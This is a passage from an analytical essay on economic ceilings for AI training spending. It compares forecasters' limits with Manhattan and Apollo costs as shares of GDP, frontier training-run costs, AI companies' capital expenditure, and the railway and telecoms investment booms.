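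A more serious problem with the revenue argument is that it can't be tested unless someone measures expected revenue separately. A ceiling of $20 billion can turn out to be wrong, but whatever a company spends, one can say afterwards that it must have expected to earn the money back. The revenue condition identifies the right quantities to estimate but provides no way to estimate them, and forecasters who tried got very different answers. GATE's best investment for 2025 was about 65 times the capital expenditure that Wachter and Wachter recorded for the five companies that year, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, some of whom also considered commercial value, expected the largest run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million.

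### What OpenAI's losses show

Expectations can also be wrong for years before anyone finds out, as long as investors cover the losses. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), and is not the same as OpenAI's cash burn.

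The company's loss per dollar of revenue fell to $1.09, from about $1.50 a quarter earlier. But its costs, calculated by adding the loss to the revenue, rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

That does not prove that OpenAI's investments are failing, because a growing company can lose more each year even if every investment pays off. Suppose that the invented company from the example starts a run every year, each three times as large as the last, and that sales grow in proportion. It spends $10 billion and earns nothing in the first year, spends $30 billion and earns $4.8 billion in the second, and spends $90 billion and earns $21.6 billion in the third. Its yearly loss rises from $10 billion to $25 billion and then to $68 billion, although each run eventually brings in more than it cost. A company whose runs never paid off would also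 report growing losses. Distinguishing the two cases would require knowing how much OpenAI spends on serving customers, how much it spends on training new models, and how long each model keeps earning.

Investors have so far taken the hopeful view. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But investors have little firm information. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. If it is hard to agree on present revenue, estimates of revenue several years ahead must be very rough.

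Telecoms history shows how wrong such estimates can be. Aschenbrenner cited the nearly $1 trillion, in today's money, that telecoms companies spent on internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001 as a precedent for investment on this scale. Wachter and Wachter cited the fibre-optic networks of the same years as an example of companies building far more than customers turned out to need. Both are right, because companies built the networks for revenue they expected, and much of it never arrived.

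### Could forecasters have known?

Neither Carey nor Lohn and Musser can fairly be blamed for failing to predict OpenAI's revenue. When Carey wrote in July 2018, OpenAI had no commercial product. Lohn and Musser published in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the forecasting tournament ended a month before the release. Even in 2024, according to Wachter and Wachter, very few people foresaw how much AI could grow, and those who did have since raised their estimates. Aschenbrenner made his forecast after OpenAI had reached $2 billion a year in sales.

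The optimists of 2018 didn't know where the money would come from either. Brockman's example was self-driving cars, but the revenue came first from chatbots and tools that write code.

The possibility of revenue was already known, however. OpenAI had mentioned economic incentive in 2018, and by 2020 a commenter on Cotra's draft was treating GPT-3's profits as a test. Aschenbrenner recalled that he and some colleagues had once built theoretical models in which people suddenly noticed how powerful AI could become, and investment then rose until the largest training runs cost several per cent of GDP. He thought that this realization had come in 2023.

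Forecasters could therefore have made their ceilings conditional on AI revenue without predicting any product. Carey could have written that company spending would stop near $20 billion unless AI began to earn money, and then estimated how much it would have to earn. With the margins and timing of the invented example, a $20 billion run breaks even on about $43 billion of added sales over three years. Forecasting those sales would have been bold in 2018, but they are far less extreme than the tenfold yearly growth in economic output that Carey said would be needed for the trend to outlast the decade.

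## What the Manhattan and Apollo projects cost as shares of GDP

Expected revenue can explain what companies spend on AI, but a government might pay for a training run that nobody expects to make money. Carey, Cotra, and Lohn and Musser all used the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme or both to judge how much anyone might pay. Their figures for the two projects run from 0.5% to 3.6% of GDP. The figures differ mostly because they measure different things, but one of them is a mistake.

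### The official comparison

Deborah Stine compared the projects in a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, written for Congress as it considered a similar push in energy research.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942 to 1946 | 1960 to 1973 |
| Cost in the money of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
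| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average year, in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Costliest year | 1946 | 1966 |
| Share of federal outlays in that year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP in that year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Federal outlays are everything the federal government spends in a year. Apollo took more than twice as large a share of them because the wartime government was so much bigger relative to the economy. Dividing one share by the other puts federal spending at about 18% of GDP in Apollo's costliest year and about 40% in the Manhattan Project's. (A level of 40% fits 1945 better than 1946, when the country was already demobilising, so the year may be off by one.)

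The Apollo programme received $3.0 billion in the 1966 fiscal year, or 0.37% of that year's GDP, which Carey gave as $815 billion. NASA as a whole received $4.5 billion, or 0.55% of GDP.

### What the forecasters measured

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) used both projects to imagine a state-run AI programme. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already urged Congress in November 2024 to fund an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

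The different shares can be converted into money by applying them to current US GDP, an estimated $33 trillion or so a year. The estimate starts from an annual rate of $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, taken from *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, and adds four quarters of growth in current dollars. GDP grew at annual rates of 4.2% and 5.8% in the first two of those quarters, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*. It then grew at 8.0%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), and at 6.2%, according to the Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau revised its data between releases, so the estimate may be slightly off.

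| Project | Source | Share | What the figure measures | At a GDP of $33 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | Congressional Research Service; Berg and Ho | 0.4% | The costliest year | $130 billion |
| Manhattan | Carey | 1% | Three years' cost over 1945 GDP | $330 billion |
| Manhattan | Cotra | 1.7% | Five years' cost over one year's GDP | $560 billion |
| Apollo | Congressional Research Service | 0.4% | The costliest year, Apollo alone | $130 billion |
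| Apollo | Carey | 0.5% | NASA's whole budget in 1966 | $170 billion |
| Apollo | Berg and Ho | 0.8% | NASA's whole budget at Apollo's peak | $260 billion |
| Apollo | Lohn and Musser | 2.2% | Share of federal outlays, given as a share of GDP | $730 billion |
| Apollo | Cotra | 3.6% | Four years' cost over one year's GDP | $1.2 trillion |

The highest figure is nine times the lowest. Training costs would take about a year to grow that much on the 2018 trend, and two and a half years at the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues measured.

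Carey described 1% of GDP as the Manhattan Project's peak. But the passage Carey quoted, from a 2017 study of AI and national security by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, compares the project's three-year cost of $2 billion with GDP in 1945 alone. Spread evenly, that cost is about 0.3% of GDP a year, which is consistent with a peak of 0.4%. Using 0.4% instead of 1% lowers Carey's government ceiling from $200 billion to $80 billion and ends the 2018 trend five or six months sooner.

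The two figures for NASA are harder to reconcile. In 1966, 0.8% of GDP would have been about $6.5 billion, or $2 billion more than the budget Carey used. Berg and Ho do not give the dollar amount behind their share, but they and Carey probably counted NASA's budget differently.

Cotra's figures look too high even when read as cumulative shares. Cotra's draft, as quoted by Hadshar, puts the Manhattan Project at about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years and Apollo at about 3.6% over its four peak years. But four years at Apollo's peak of 0.4% would total only 1.6%, and the entire fourteen-year programme cost 2.4% of 1966 GDP.

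Dividing each project's full cost by GDP at about the time it began reproduces both percentages. The Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion is 1.7% of the roughly $130 billion economy of 1941, and Apollo's $19.4 billion is 3.6% of the roughly $540 billion economy of 1960. If that is what Cotra did, the calculation overstates the burden, because the economy was much larger by the time the government spent most of the money. Using GDP in the costliest years gives about 1% for the Manhattan Project and 2.4% for Apollo.

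This need not change Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP for a single run, because the cap assumes a whole project costing 5% of a year's GDP, which is more than either historical figure. A cap based on spending 0.4% of GDP a year for four years, with a fifth of the total going to the final run as Cotra assumes, would be about 0.3% of GDP, or roughly $100 billion today. Under this lower cap, a milestone too expensive for the original one would arrive about two years later, at Cotra's rates of progress in chips and algorithms.

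### The 2.2% error

Lohn and Musser put Apollo's cost at 2.2% of GDP, or about $450 billion, citing Stine's report, but they seem to have read the wrong column. The report gives 2.2% as Apollo's share of federal outlays in its most expensive year and, in the next column, 0.4% as its share of GDP.

The figure of 2.2% of GDP cannot be right. In 1966, that share would have been about $18 billion in the dollars of the time, four times NASA's budget and almost as much as Apollo cost in all fourteen years. Apollo cost an average of $1.4 billion a year, less than half of what it received in 1966, its costliest year.

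With the correct share, the comparison figure falls from $450 billion to about $80 billion:

$450 billion × 0.4 ÷ 2.2 = $82 billion

The original amount is 5.5 times the corrected one, or about two and a half doublings. At one doubling every 3.4 months, training costs would have passed the corrected amount in February 2024, about eight months before passing the original amount in October 2024.

The correction slightly strengthens Lohn and Musser's case, because their error had set the ceiling too high. Training costs would have reached the correct Apollo figure 25 months after publication instead of 33, near the start of the two-to-three-year range in which they expected the trend to end.

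It matters more to anyone who uses the $450 billion to estimate what a government might pay. If costs start from a realistic model in 2021 and grow 2.4-fold a year, they reach $82 billion in 2031 and $450 billion in 2033.

### Shares of GDP and constant prices

Updating an old cost by its share of GDP, even the correct share, gives a higher figure than adjusting for inflation, because the economy has grown much faster than prices. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, a blog post by the technology investor Tunguz, puts the whole Manhattan Project at $36 billion in 2025 dollars. A single year of spending at 0.4% of current GDP would be $130 billion, almost four times as much.

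Constant prices show roughly what the project's labour and materials would cost today, while a share of GDP shows what fraction of its output the country gave up for it. Forecasters who want to know how large a sacrifice a government might accept are right to use the share, but they cannot call the same share of today's GDP the cost of another Manhattan Project, because repeating the original would cost far less.

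### Why a past cost is not a maximum

If the United States once spent 0.4% of GDP on a project, that share is a lower bound on the most it could have spent. It would be a good estimate of that maximum only if something had stopped the government from spending more.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the first estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. It cost $2.2 billion over five years, about fifteen times as much. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" without knowing what the money was for. The project ended because it had built the bomb and Congress had set up a civilian agency to take over. Its final cost reflects how hard it was to make uranium and plutonium, not how much the country could afford.

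Apollo is a better example of a political limit than the Manhattan Project, since Congress knew what it was paying for. But its cost also depended on a fixed goal. Of the $19.4 billion total, $6.4 billion went on Saturn V rockets, $3.7 billion on command and service modules and $2.2 billion on lunar modules. Funding peaked three years before the first landing. The total shows what it cost to reach the Moon by the route NASA chose, but not whether Congress would have paid for twice as many rockets or cancelled the programme if the task had needed them.

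In wartime, a country can spend a far larger share of GDP than either project took. Tunguz puts the cost of the Second World War to the United States at 37.8% of GDP in 1944, more than ninety times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Tunguz's list mixes cumulative and yearly costs, so it is a poor basis for fine comparisons, but the official figures imply a similar level. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 1.0% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP, which means the government was spending about 40% of GDP. At the current size of the economy, 37.8% of GDP is about $12.5 trillion a year.

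No government would spend as large a share of GDP on a training run as the war budget took. That budget paid for armies, fleets and aircraft, and people accepted it because they thought the country was in danger, so it is no better than Apollo as a ceiling for AI. It does show that the economy could divert far more than 0.4% of GDP, and that the amount depends heavily on how serious the government thinks the threat is. A forecaster who sets the limit at what a state would spend in an emergency has to specify the kind of emergency.

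The nuclear programme soon outgrew the Manhattan Project. Carey puts later spending on nuclear weapons at 4.5% of GDP, which would be about $1.5 trillion a year today, but this estimate is unreliable. It comes from multiplying the average share of the defence budget spent on nuclear weapons from 1947 to 1952 (30%) by the defence budget in 1952 (15% of GDP). The United States was fighting in Korea in 1952 and had spent much less on defence a few years earlier, so 4.5% is plausible for that year at most. Even half that share would be more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak. The government spent far more on producing nuclear weapons once it knew they worked than on finding out whether they would, so a ceiling based on the Manhattan Project covers only the earlier stage.

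One can reasonably defend the 0.4% figure as a forecast of what a government will probably spend, but Carey was looking for the most it could spend. The history of energy research gives the forecast some support. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge the country would face in its lifetime, apart from preventing war. Yet federal spending on energy technology peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo reached. In peacetime, then, most governments may lack the political will to spend 0.4%, even on a technology they call vital.

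Stine doubted that the two projects were a useful guide for energy policy, partly because the government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, while new energy technology had to attract private buyers. AI also depends on private buyers, so in this respect it is closer to energy than to the bomb. A ceiling based on the share of GDP that governments spent on the two projects leaves out the money that private buyers and investors are willing to add.

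## Whether spending reached the ceilings

Whether spending reached the ceilings depends on whether they are compared with the cost of a single training run or with companies' broader spending. No known training run has come close to the $20 billion that Carey thought a company might pay. The highest published estimate is about $490 million, for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. But OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned more than $700 billion of capital expenditure.

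### The cost of one run

An amortised cost counts only electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, so a three-month run uses up about 8% of the hardware's value. A rental cost is the hours of chip time multiplied by the price a cloud company charges. For the models they studied, rental costs were on average about twice as high as amortised costs. Buying all the hardware costs 10 to 100 times the amortised amount.

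| Year of the run | Costliest run with a published estimate | Estimate | Kind of cost | $20 billion divided by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | GPT-3 (2020) | $4.6 million | Rental | 4,300 |
| 2022 | GPT-4 | $40 million | Amortised | 500 |
| 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra | $30 million | Amortised | 670 |
| 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | About $400 million | Rental | 50 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | Rental and amortised | 41 |

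The first row covers four years because costs hardly changed. At rental prices, GPT-3 cost about as much as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. No estimate for 2026 exceeds the earlier record. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record training cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, when it was still roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

The recent figures are rough because the companies no longer publish details of their training runs. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $400 million, the low ends give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated 246 million chip-hours from xAI's disclosures about the previous model and the company's often vague statements about how much it had scaled up. At about $2 per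 chip-hour, that comes to $490 million. The amortised cost with electricity was the same.

Cotra had expected someone to be willing to pay $1 billion for a run by 2025. Grok 4 cost about half that, and somewhat less than half in the 2020 dollars that Cotra used. But her forecast also covered unpublished runs, and multiplying Grok 4's cost by the factor of two to eight that she used for those gives $1 billion to $4 billion. Cottier and colleagues noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that somebody would probably spend close to $1 billion on a run that year. Cotra's forecast was thus either right or too high by about a factor of two. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did much worse, with a median for 2050 of $300 million, which GPT-4.5 had probably passed by the autumn of 2024.

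Training costs are still rising quickly. Grok 4 cost twelve times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so the record cost grew about 2.9-fold a year. That is between the 2.4-fold that Cottier and colleagues measured and the 3.5-fold in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. Starting from Grok 4 and growing 3.5-fold a year, the cost of the largest run would reach $20 billion in mid-2028 and Carey's government ceiling of $200 billion in 2030. At 2.4-fold a year, it would reach those amounts in late 2029 and 2032. On the 2018 trend, it would have reached both between 2021 and early 2024.

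A training run has come close to the compute that Carey associated with the private ceiling, for far less money. At Carey's rates, $20 billion would buy at least 7 million petaFLOP/s-days, about enough for the childhood milestone. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Epoch AI, or nearly 6 million petaFLOP/s-days, for a fortieth of the price. The run came several years later than the 2018 trend implied, so chips had more time to improve, and Carey's starting price also included preliminary experiments. Anyone who used the ceiling to judge which milestones were affordable would have overestimated their cost.

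### One company's yearly spending on research and computing

Carey based the private ceiling on 2017 research budgets. Alphabet's has more than tripled since then, to $61.1 billion in 2025. The $10 million that Carey assumed for AlphaGo Zero was about 0.06% of Google's research budget at the time. Grok 4's cost equals 0.8% of Alphabet's 2025 budget. As a share of the research budget of a company Alphabet's size, the cost of the most expensive run has therefore grown about thirteenfold since 2017, but it is still below 1%.

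OpenAI is a better example of how a company that only does AI divides its money. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing costs from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors.

| What OpenAI used the computing for | Cost in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Running models for users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

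These figures are rental costs, since OpenAI owned few chips. They include projections for the last quarter and leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. The reports listed $1 billion of research computing as one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. For the research figure, Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion.

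Most of the research computing goes to experiments at various scales, to generating artificial training data and to models that a company never releases. Final runs take a minority of research computing at other developers too. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research computing when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each released model from the number of operations, the likely efficiency of the chips and rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

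A company that follows others can learn from them which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's does not. Much of MiniMax's share comes from one video model whose cost is uncertain, and without that model the share falls to about 12%. Three companies are too few to explain the differences, but final runs were a small part of total spending at all three.

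Carey set the private ceiling by assuming that a company would put its entire research budget into one experiment. GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI trained in 2024, used about 8% of the company's research computing that year. At that share, a company would have to spend $250 billion a year on research computing alone for a single run to cost $20 billion.

Total spending by the AI companies, by contrast, has passed the 2017 budgets. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 2026 figure is more than Amazon and Google together spent on all their research in 2017. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances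 of AI*.

Both companies spend some of this money on running models for their users rather than on research. Research's share of OpenAI's computing spending seems to be falling, from about 74% in 2024 to about 56% in 2025, based on a projected $9 billion for research out of that year's $16 billion. If research takes between 56% and 74% of the $50 billion for 2026, OpenAI would spend $28 billion to $37 billion on research computing. That amount would stay under $20 billion only if research took less than 40% of the total.

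### Capital expenditure beside the megaprojects

The five largest American cloud and internet companies invested about $380 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the quarterly reports of four of them, excluding Oracle. These four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and almost as much as in all of 2024. They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. This was slightly less than they had planned in July, because Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion after suppliers delivered capacity late.

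| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, costliest year | | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme, costliest year | | 0.4% |
| Four companies, 2024 | About $250 billion | 0.9% |
| Five companies, 2025 | About $380 billion | 1.2% |
| Four companies, 2026 (planned) | $720 billion to $740 billion | 2.2% |
| Four companies, 2027 (Fitzgerald's expectation) | About $1 trillion | About 3% |

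The 2026 share uses a GDP of $33 trillion. Each of the four companies planned to invest at least as large a share of GDP as either megaproject took at its peak. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion (0.67%), Google $195 billion to $205 billion (about 0.6%), Microsoft $170 billion (0.5%), and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion (just over 0.4%). Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026 also exceeds the $200 billion that Carey thought a government might spend on an AI experiment.

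The companies gave no totals for 2027, but they told investors that spending would "accelerate" or "increase significantly". Fitzgerald inferred a trillion dollars from this. The market research firm TrendForce forecast that nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese ones, would spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

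These shares overstate how much of the American economy goes into AI. The companies build data centres in many countries, but the table divides their worldwide spending by American output alone. Some of the money also has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending, and much of the rest paid for things like warehouses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that part of the spending goes to maintaining existing systems and securing future capacity, so it buys no additional compute now.

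Even large corrections would not bring the total down to the megaprojects' level. More than 80% of the money in the 2026 plans would have to be abroad or unrelated to AI to reduce the total to 0.4% of GDP, about $130 billion. Google attributed the vast majority of its third-quarter spending to computing infrastructure that supports its AI investments. Companies beyond these four are also building, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that AI investment by everyone would approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during the year. That equals 3% of American GDP. World output is the better comparison for worldwide spending, and the investment equals a little under 1% of it, still more than twice the share of American GDP that either project took.

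Capital expenditure far outgrew the cost of a training run, partly because the companies that own most AI chips also use them for many other things. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the cost of a single run correctly and still badly underestimated how many chips the world would buy.

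### When the 2018 trend ended

Compute in the largest training runs stopped doubling every 3.4 months at about the time OpenAI published its chart. GPT-3, in May 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in October 2017. At the earlier rate, compute would have doubled nine times in those 31 months.

The 2021 forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* reached the same result, but the comments beneath it show that such counts can depend heavily on a single system. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar at 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about fifteen times as much as AlphaGo Zero, which would have kept the trend roughly on track into 2019. It assumed that each of 600 agents, the competing copies of the program, had sixteen chips for the full fourteen days of training. The post's author used DeepMind's later journal paper, which described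 12 agents training for 44 days, and arrived at about a twelfth of the earlier figure. Another commenter found that this was still too high by a factor of three because of a confusion between chips and the boards that hold them. With either correction, AlphaStar does not extend the trend.

Including AlphaGo Zero also makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards, because the system was unusually expensive for its time. Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth in a larger sample, which suggests that the trend was steep partly because of which 15 systems OpenAI chose, and that the trend changed less in 2018 than the chart shows.

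Growth then picked up again. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute rose about 1,600-fold in 62 months, doubling every 5.8 months. Epoch AI's trend for leading language models since 2020 is slightly faster, with compute doubling every 5.2 months, or growing fivefold a year. Under the 2018 trend, compute would have grown more than elevenfold a year. If Lohn and Musser's version of that trend had continued to July 2025, a training run would have used about 6 billion petaFLOP/s-days, a thousand times what Grok 4 used. At their price of $450 per petaFLOP/s-day, it would have cost nearly $2.8 trillion.

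Carey was therefore right that this rate could not last, as were Lohn and Musser. But they expected money to run out, and growth ended long before that could have happened. When growth stalled, the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and GPT-3's cost would have had to rise about 4,000-fold to reach $20 billion. Even the cheapest of Lohn and Musser's comparisons, the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility, cost seven times as much as Grok 4. Something other than a spending ceiling stopped the trend, perhaps that nobody yet had a good reason to spend $100 million on a run.

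The later growth also came mostly from spending. If compute grows fivefold a year and costs grow 3.5-fold, cheaper computing contributes the remaining factor of about 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth. A forecaster who accepted that the trend had ended and concluded that costs would stay roughly level, as several of the tournament's superforecasters did, would have missed this rise in spending.

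### Other methods used more compute too

Lohn and Musser expected growth in compute to slow and researchers to rely more on better algorithms and on adapting existing models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seems at first to support this prediction. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. It still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as writing code.

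The saving came from the second stage of training. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. In the second, post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful, and until late 2024 they typically used about a hundredth as much compute for this stage as for the first. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example, in round numbers, of a model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve equal performance after $20 million of pre-training, so the final run would cost about a tenth as much.

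GPT-5 fit a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, but they did not always produce the best models. Lohn and Musser's expectation was fairly accurate for the most widely used models from 2023 to 2025.

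OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run for its main model got smaller, because developing new methods takes many experiments. Better algorithms made each dollar of compute more useful, and OpenAI responded by buying more compute. Lohn and Musser had treated algorithms mainly as a way to manage when nobody could afford more compute, which poorly described the companies' budgets.

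Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training used little compute only because it had started from a low level, and by one estimate developers were increasing that compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would grow from a hundredth of the total to match pre-training in about eight months. After that, increasing post-training further would add almost as much to the cost of a run as increasing pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI's next main model would need more compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction covers only one company, and Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good training data or practice problems could make it wrong.

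### Can the one-run ceilings be defended?

Carey, Cotra, and Lohn and Musser wrote about the cost of a single run or experiment, and none predicted how much companies would spend on data centres. Someone could therefore argue that comparing their ceilings with capital expenditure is unfair, and that the ceilings were never breached.

This holds up well for final runs. Multiplying Grok 4's cost by eight, the top of Cotra's range for secret runs, gives about $4 billion. A company would also have had trouble reaching $20 billion if it had tried. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. Using all of it for three months, at $2 an hour per chip, would have cost about $6.5 billion. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers and put all its computing in the third quarter of 2026 into a single run, that run would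 have cost about $10 billion.

The argument is weaker for what Carey called an experiment. The $10 million starting cost included the preliminary work on AlphaGo Zero, so the ceiling should be compared with the cost of developing a model, not just its final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's development used about $90 million of hardware value in all, compared with $40 million for the final run. Judging by OpenAI's figures for 2024, its ratio was much larger, about ten to one, though that computing supported many models and some of it will benefit later ones. If a year of OpenAI's research counted as a single large experiment, its cost would probably have passed $20 billion in 2026. That is a generous way to count, but Carey's ceiling was also a whole year's research budget.

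The hardware behind a run is a bigger problem for the defence. A typical one-gigawatt data centre now costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI. The Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. Both sums exceed any company's entire research budget in 2017. No single run has to recoup the cost of a data centre, because the building also serves customers, so the money came from a much larger budget than the one for research.

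Carey's calculation had the largest run reaching $20 billion by 2022, but the most expensive run that year cost about $40 million. The ceiling was therefore not what held spending down, and we can't tell from spending staying below it whether it was set at the right level. The same is true of the government ceiling and of Cotra's 1% of GDP. The level of any of these limits will not begin to matter until a company spends at least several billion dollars on a run and decides against a larger one it could pay for.

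The reasoning from past budgets to future ones did fail. Carey set the private ceiling by treating the research budget of 2017 as roughly the most that a company could put into AI. Google's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $51.4 billion, three times what it spent on research in all of 2017. Spending on AI did not level off near a research budget, and it passed the Manhattan Project's and Apollo's peak shares of GDP without slowing. The ceilings can still be defended as claims about a single final run, but then they no longer support the conclusion that people drew from them, that money for AI would soon stop growing.

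## What limits AI spending if past budgets do not

In 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about 2.2% of US GDP, more than five times the peak share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. There must still be a limit to the share of GDP they can invest. Their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. If it kept growing at that rate while the economy grew by 5% a year in current dollars, it would reach about 12% of GDP in 2029 and 21% in 2030. That would be more than the current share of all US private investment in buildings, equipment and software, which is roughly 17% by Wachter and Wachter's figures.

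Growth at this pace therefore has to end within a few years, as the 2018 trend did, but that does not show whether spending will level off at 3% of GDP or at 10%.

### Railways and telecoms

Infrastructure that investors built for profit is a closer precedent than Apollo. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives average shares of GDP for several American booms, and Wachter and Wachter give a peak for telecoms. Tunguz cites a 1960 study to put the peak for American railways at 6%. The peak for British railways is investment in 1847 divided by GDP. The magazine Property Chronicle puts that investment at £44 million, and Odlyzko's *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012) puts GDP at £460 million to £600 million. The average for British railways comes from Aschenbrenner.

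| Boom | Peak year | Average over the boom |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 7% to 10% (1847) | 4% (1841 to 1850) |
| American railways | 6% (1870) | 2.4% (1865 to 1890) |
| American electrification | | 1.1% (1905 to 1925) |
| Interstate highways (public money) | | 1.6% (1956 to 1973) |
| American telecoms | 1.5% (late 1990s) | 0.8% (1996 to 2003) |
| AI data centres | 2.2% so far (2026, planned) | 2.8% (2025 to 2032, projected) |

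Peaks were around twice the averages, so figures in one column are not comparable with figures in the other. AI investment has passed the telecoms peak but is well below either railway peak. The 2.8% projection assumes that developers spend $8.2 trillion to build 200 gigawatts of American data centres, at $8.2 billion for every 200 megawatts. The country has about 50 gigawatts now, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that shortages of chips or power could prevent much of the expansion.

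Cumulative shares for Britain are less certain. Odlyzko (2024), in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, writes that the booms of the 1840s and 1860s each took 15% to 20% of GDP. The paper's table of railway capital suggests that this range is right for the 1860s but too low for the 1840s. Railway companies had raised £240 million by 1850, including roughly £70 million from a boom in the 1830s. The remaining £170 million is 28% to 37% of a year's GDP, close to the 40% that Aschenbrenner cited.

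### How the earlier booms ended

Individual shareholders paid for most British railways in the 1840s. They put down a small deposit, perhaps £1 on a £20 share, and the company called for the rest as construction went on. Share prices peaked in mid-1845 and fell for about four years, but investment kept rising until 1847 because shareholders had already committed themselves. The lines cost more to build and run than promoters had expected, and fewer people used them. Investors had hoped for dividends of 10%, but the average ordinary share paid 1.83% in 1850.

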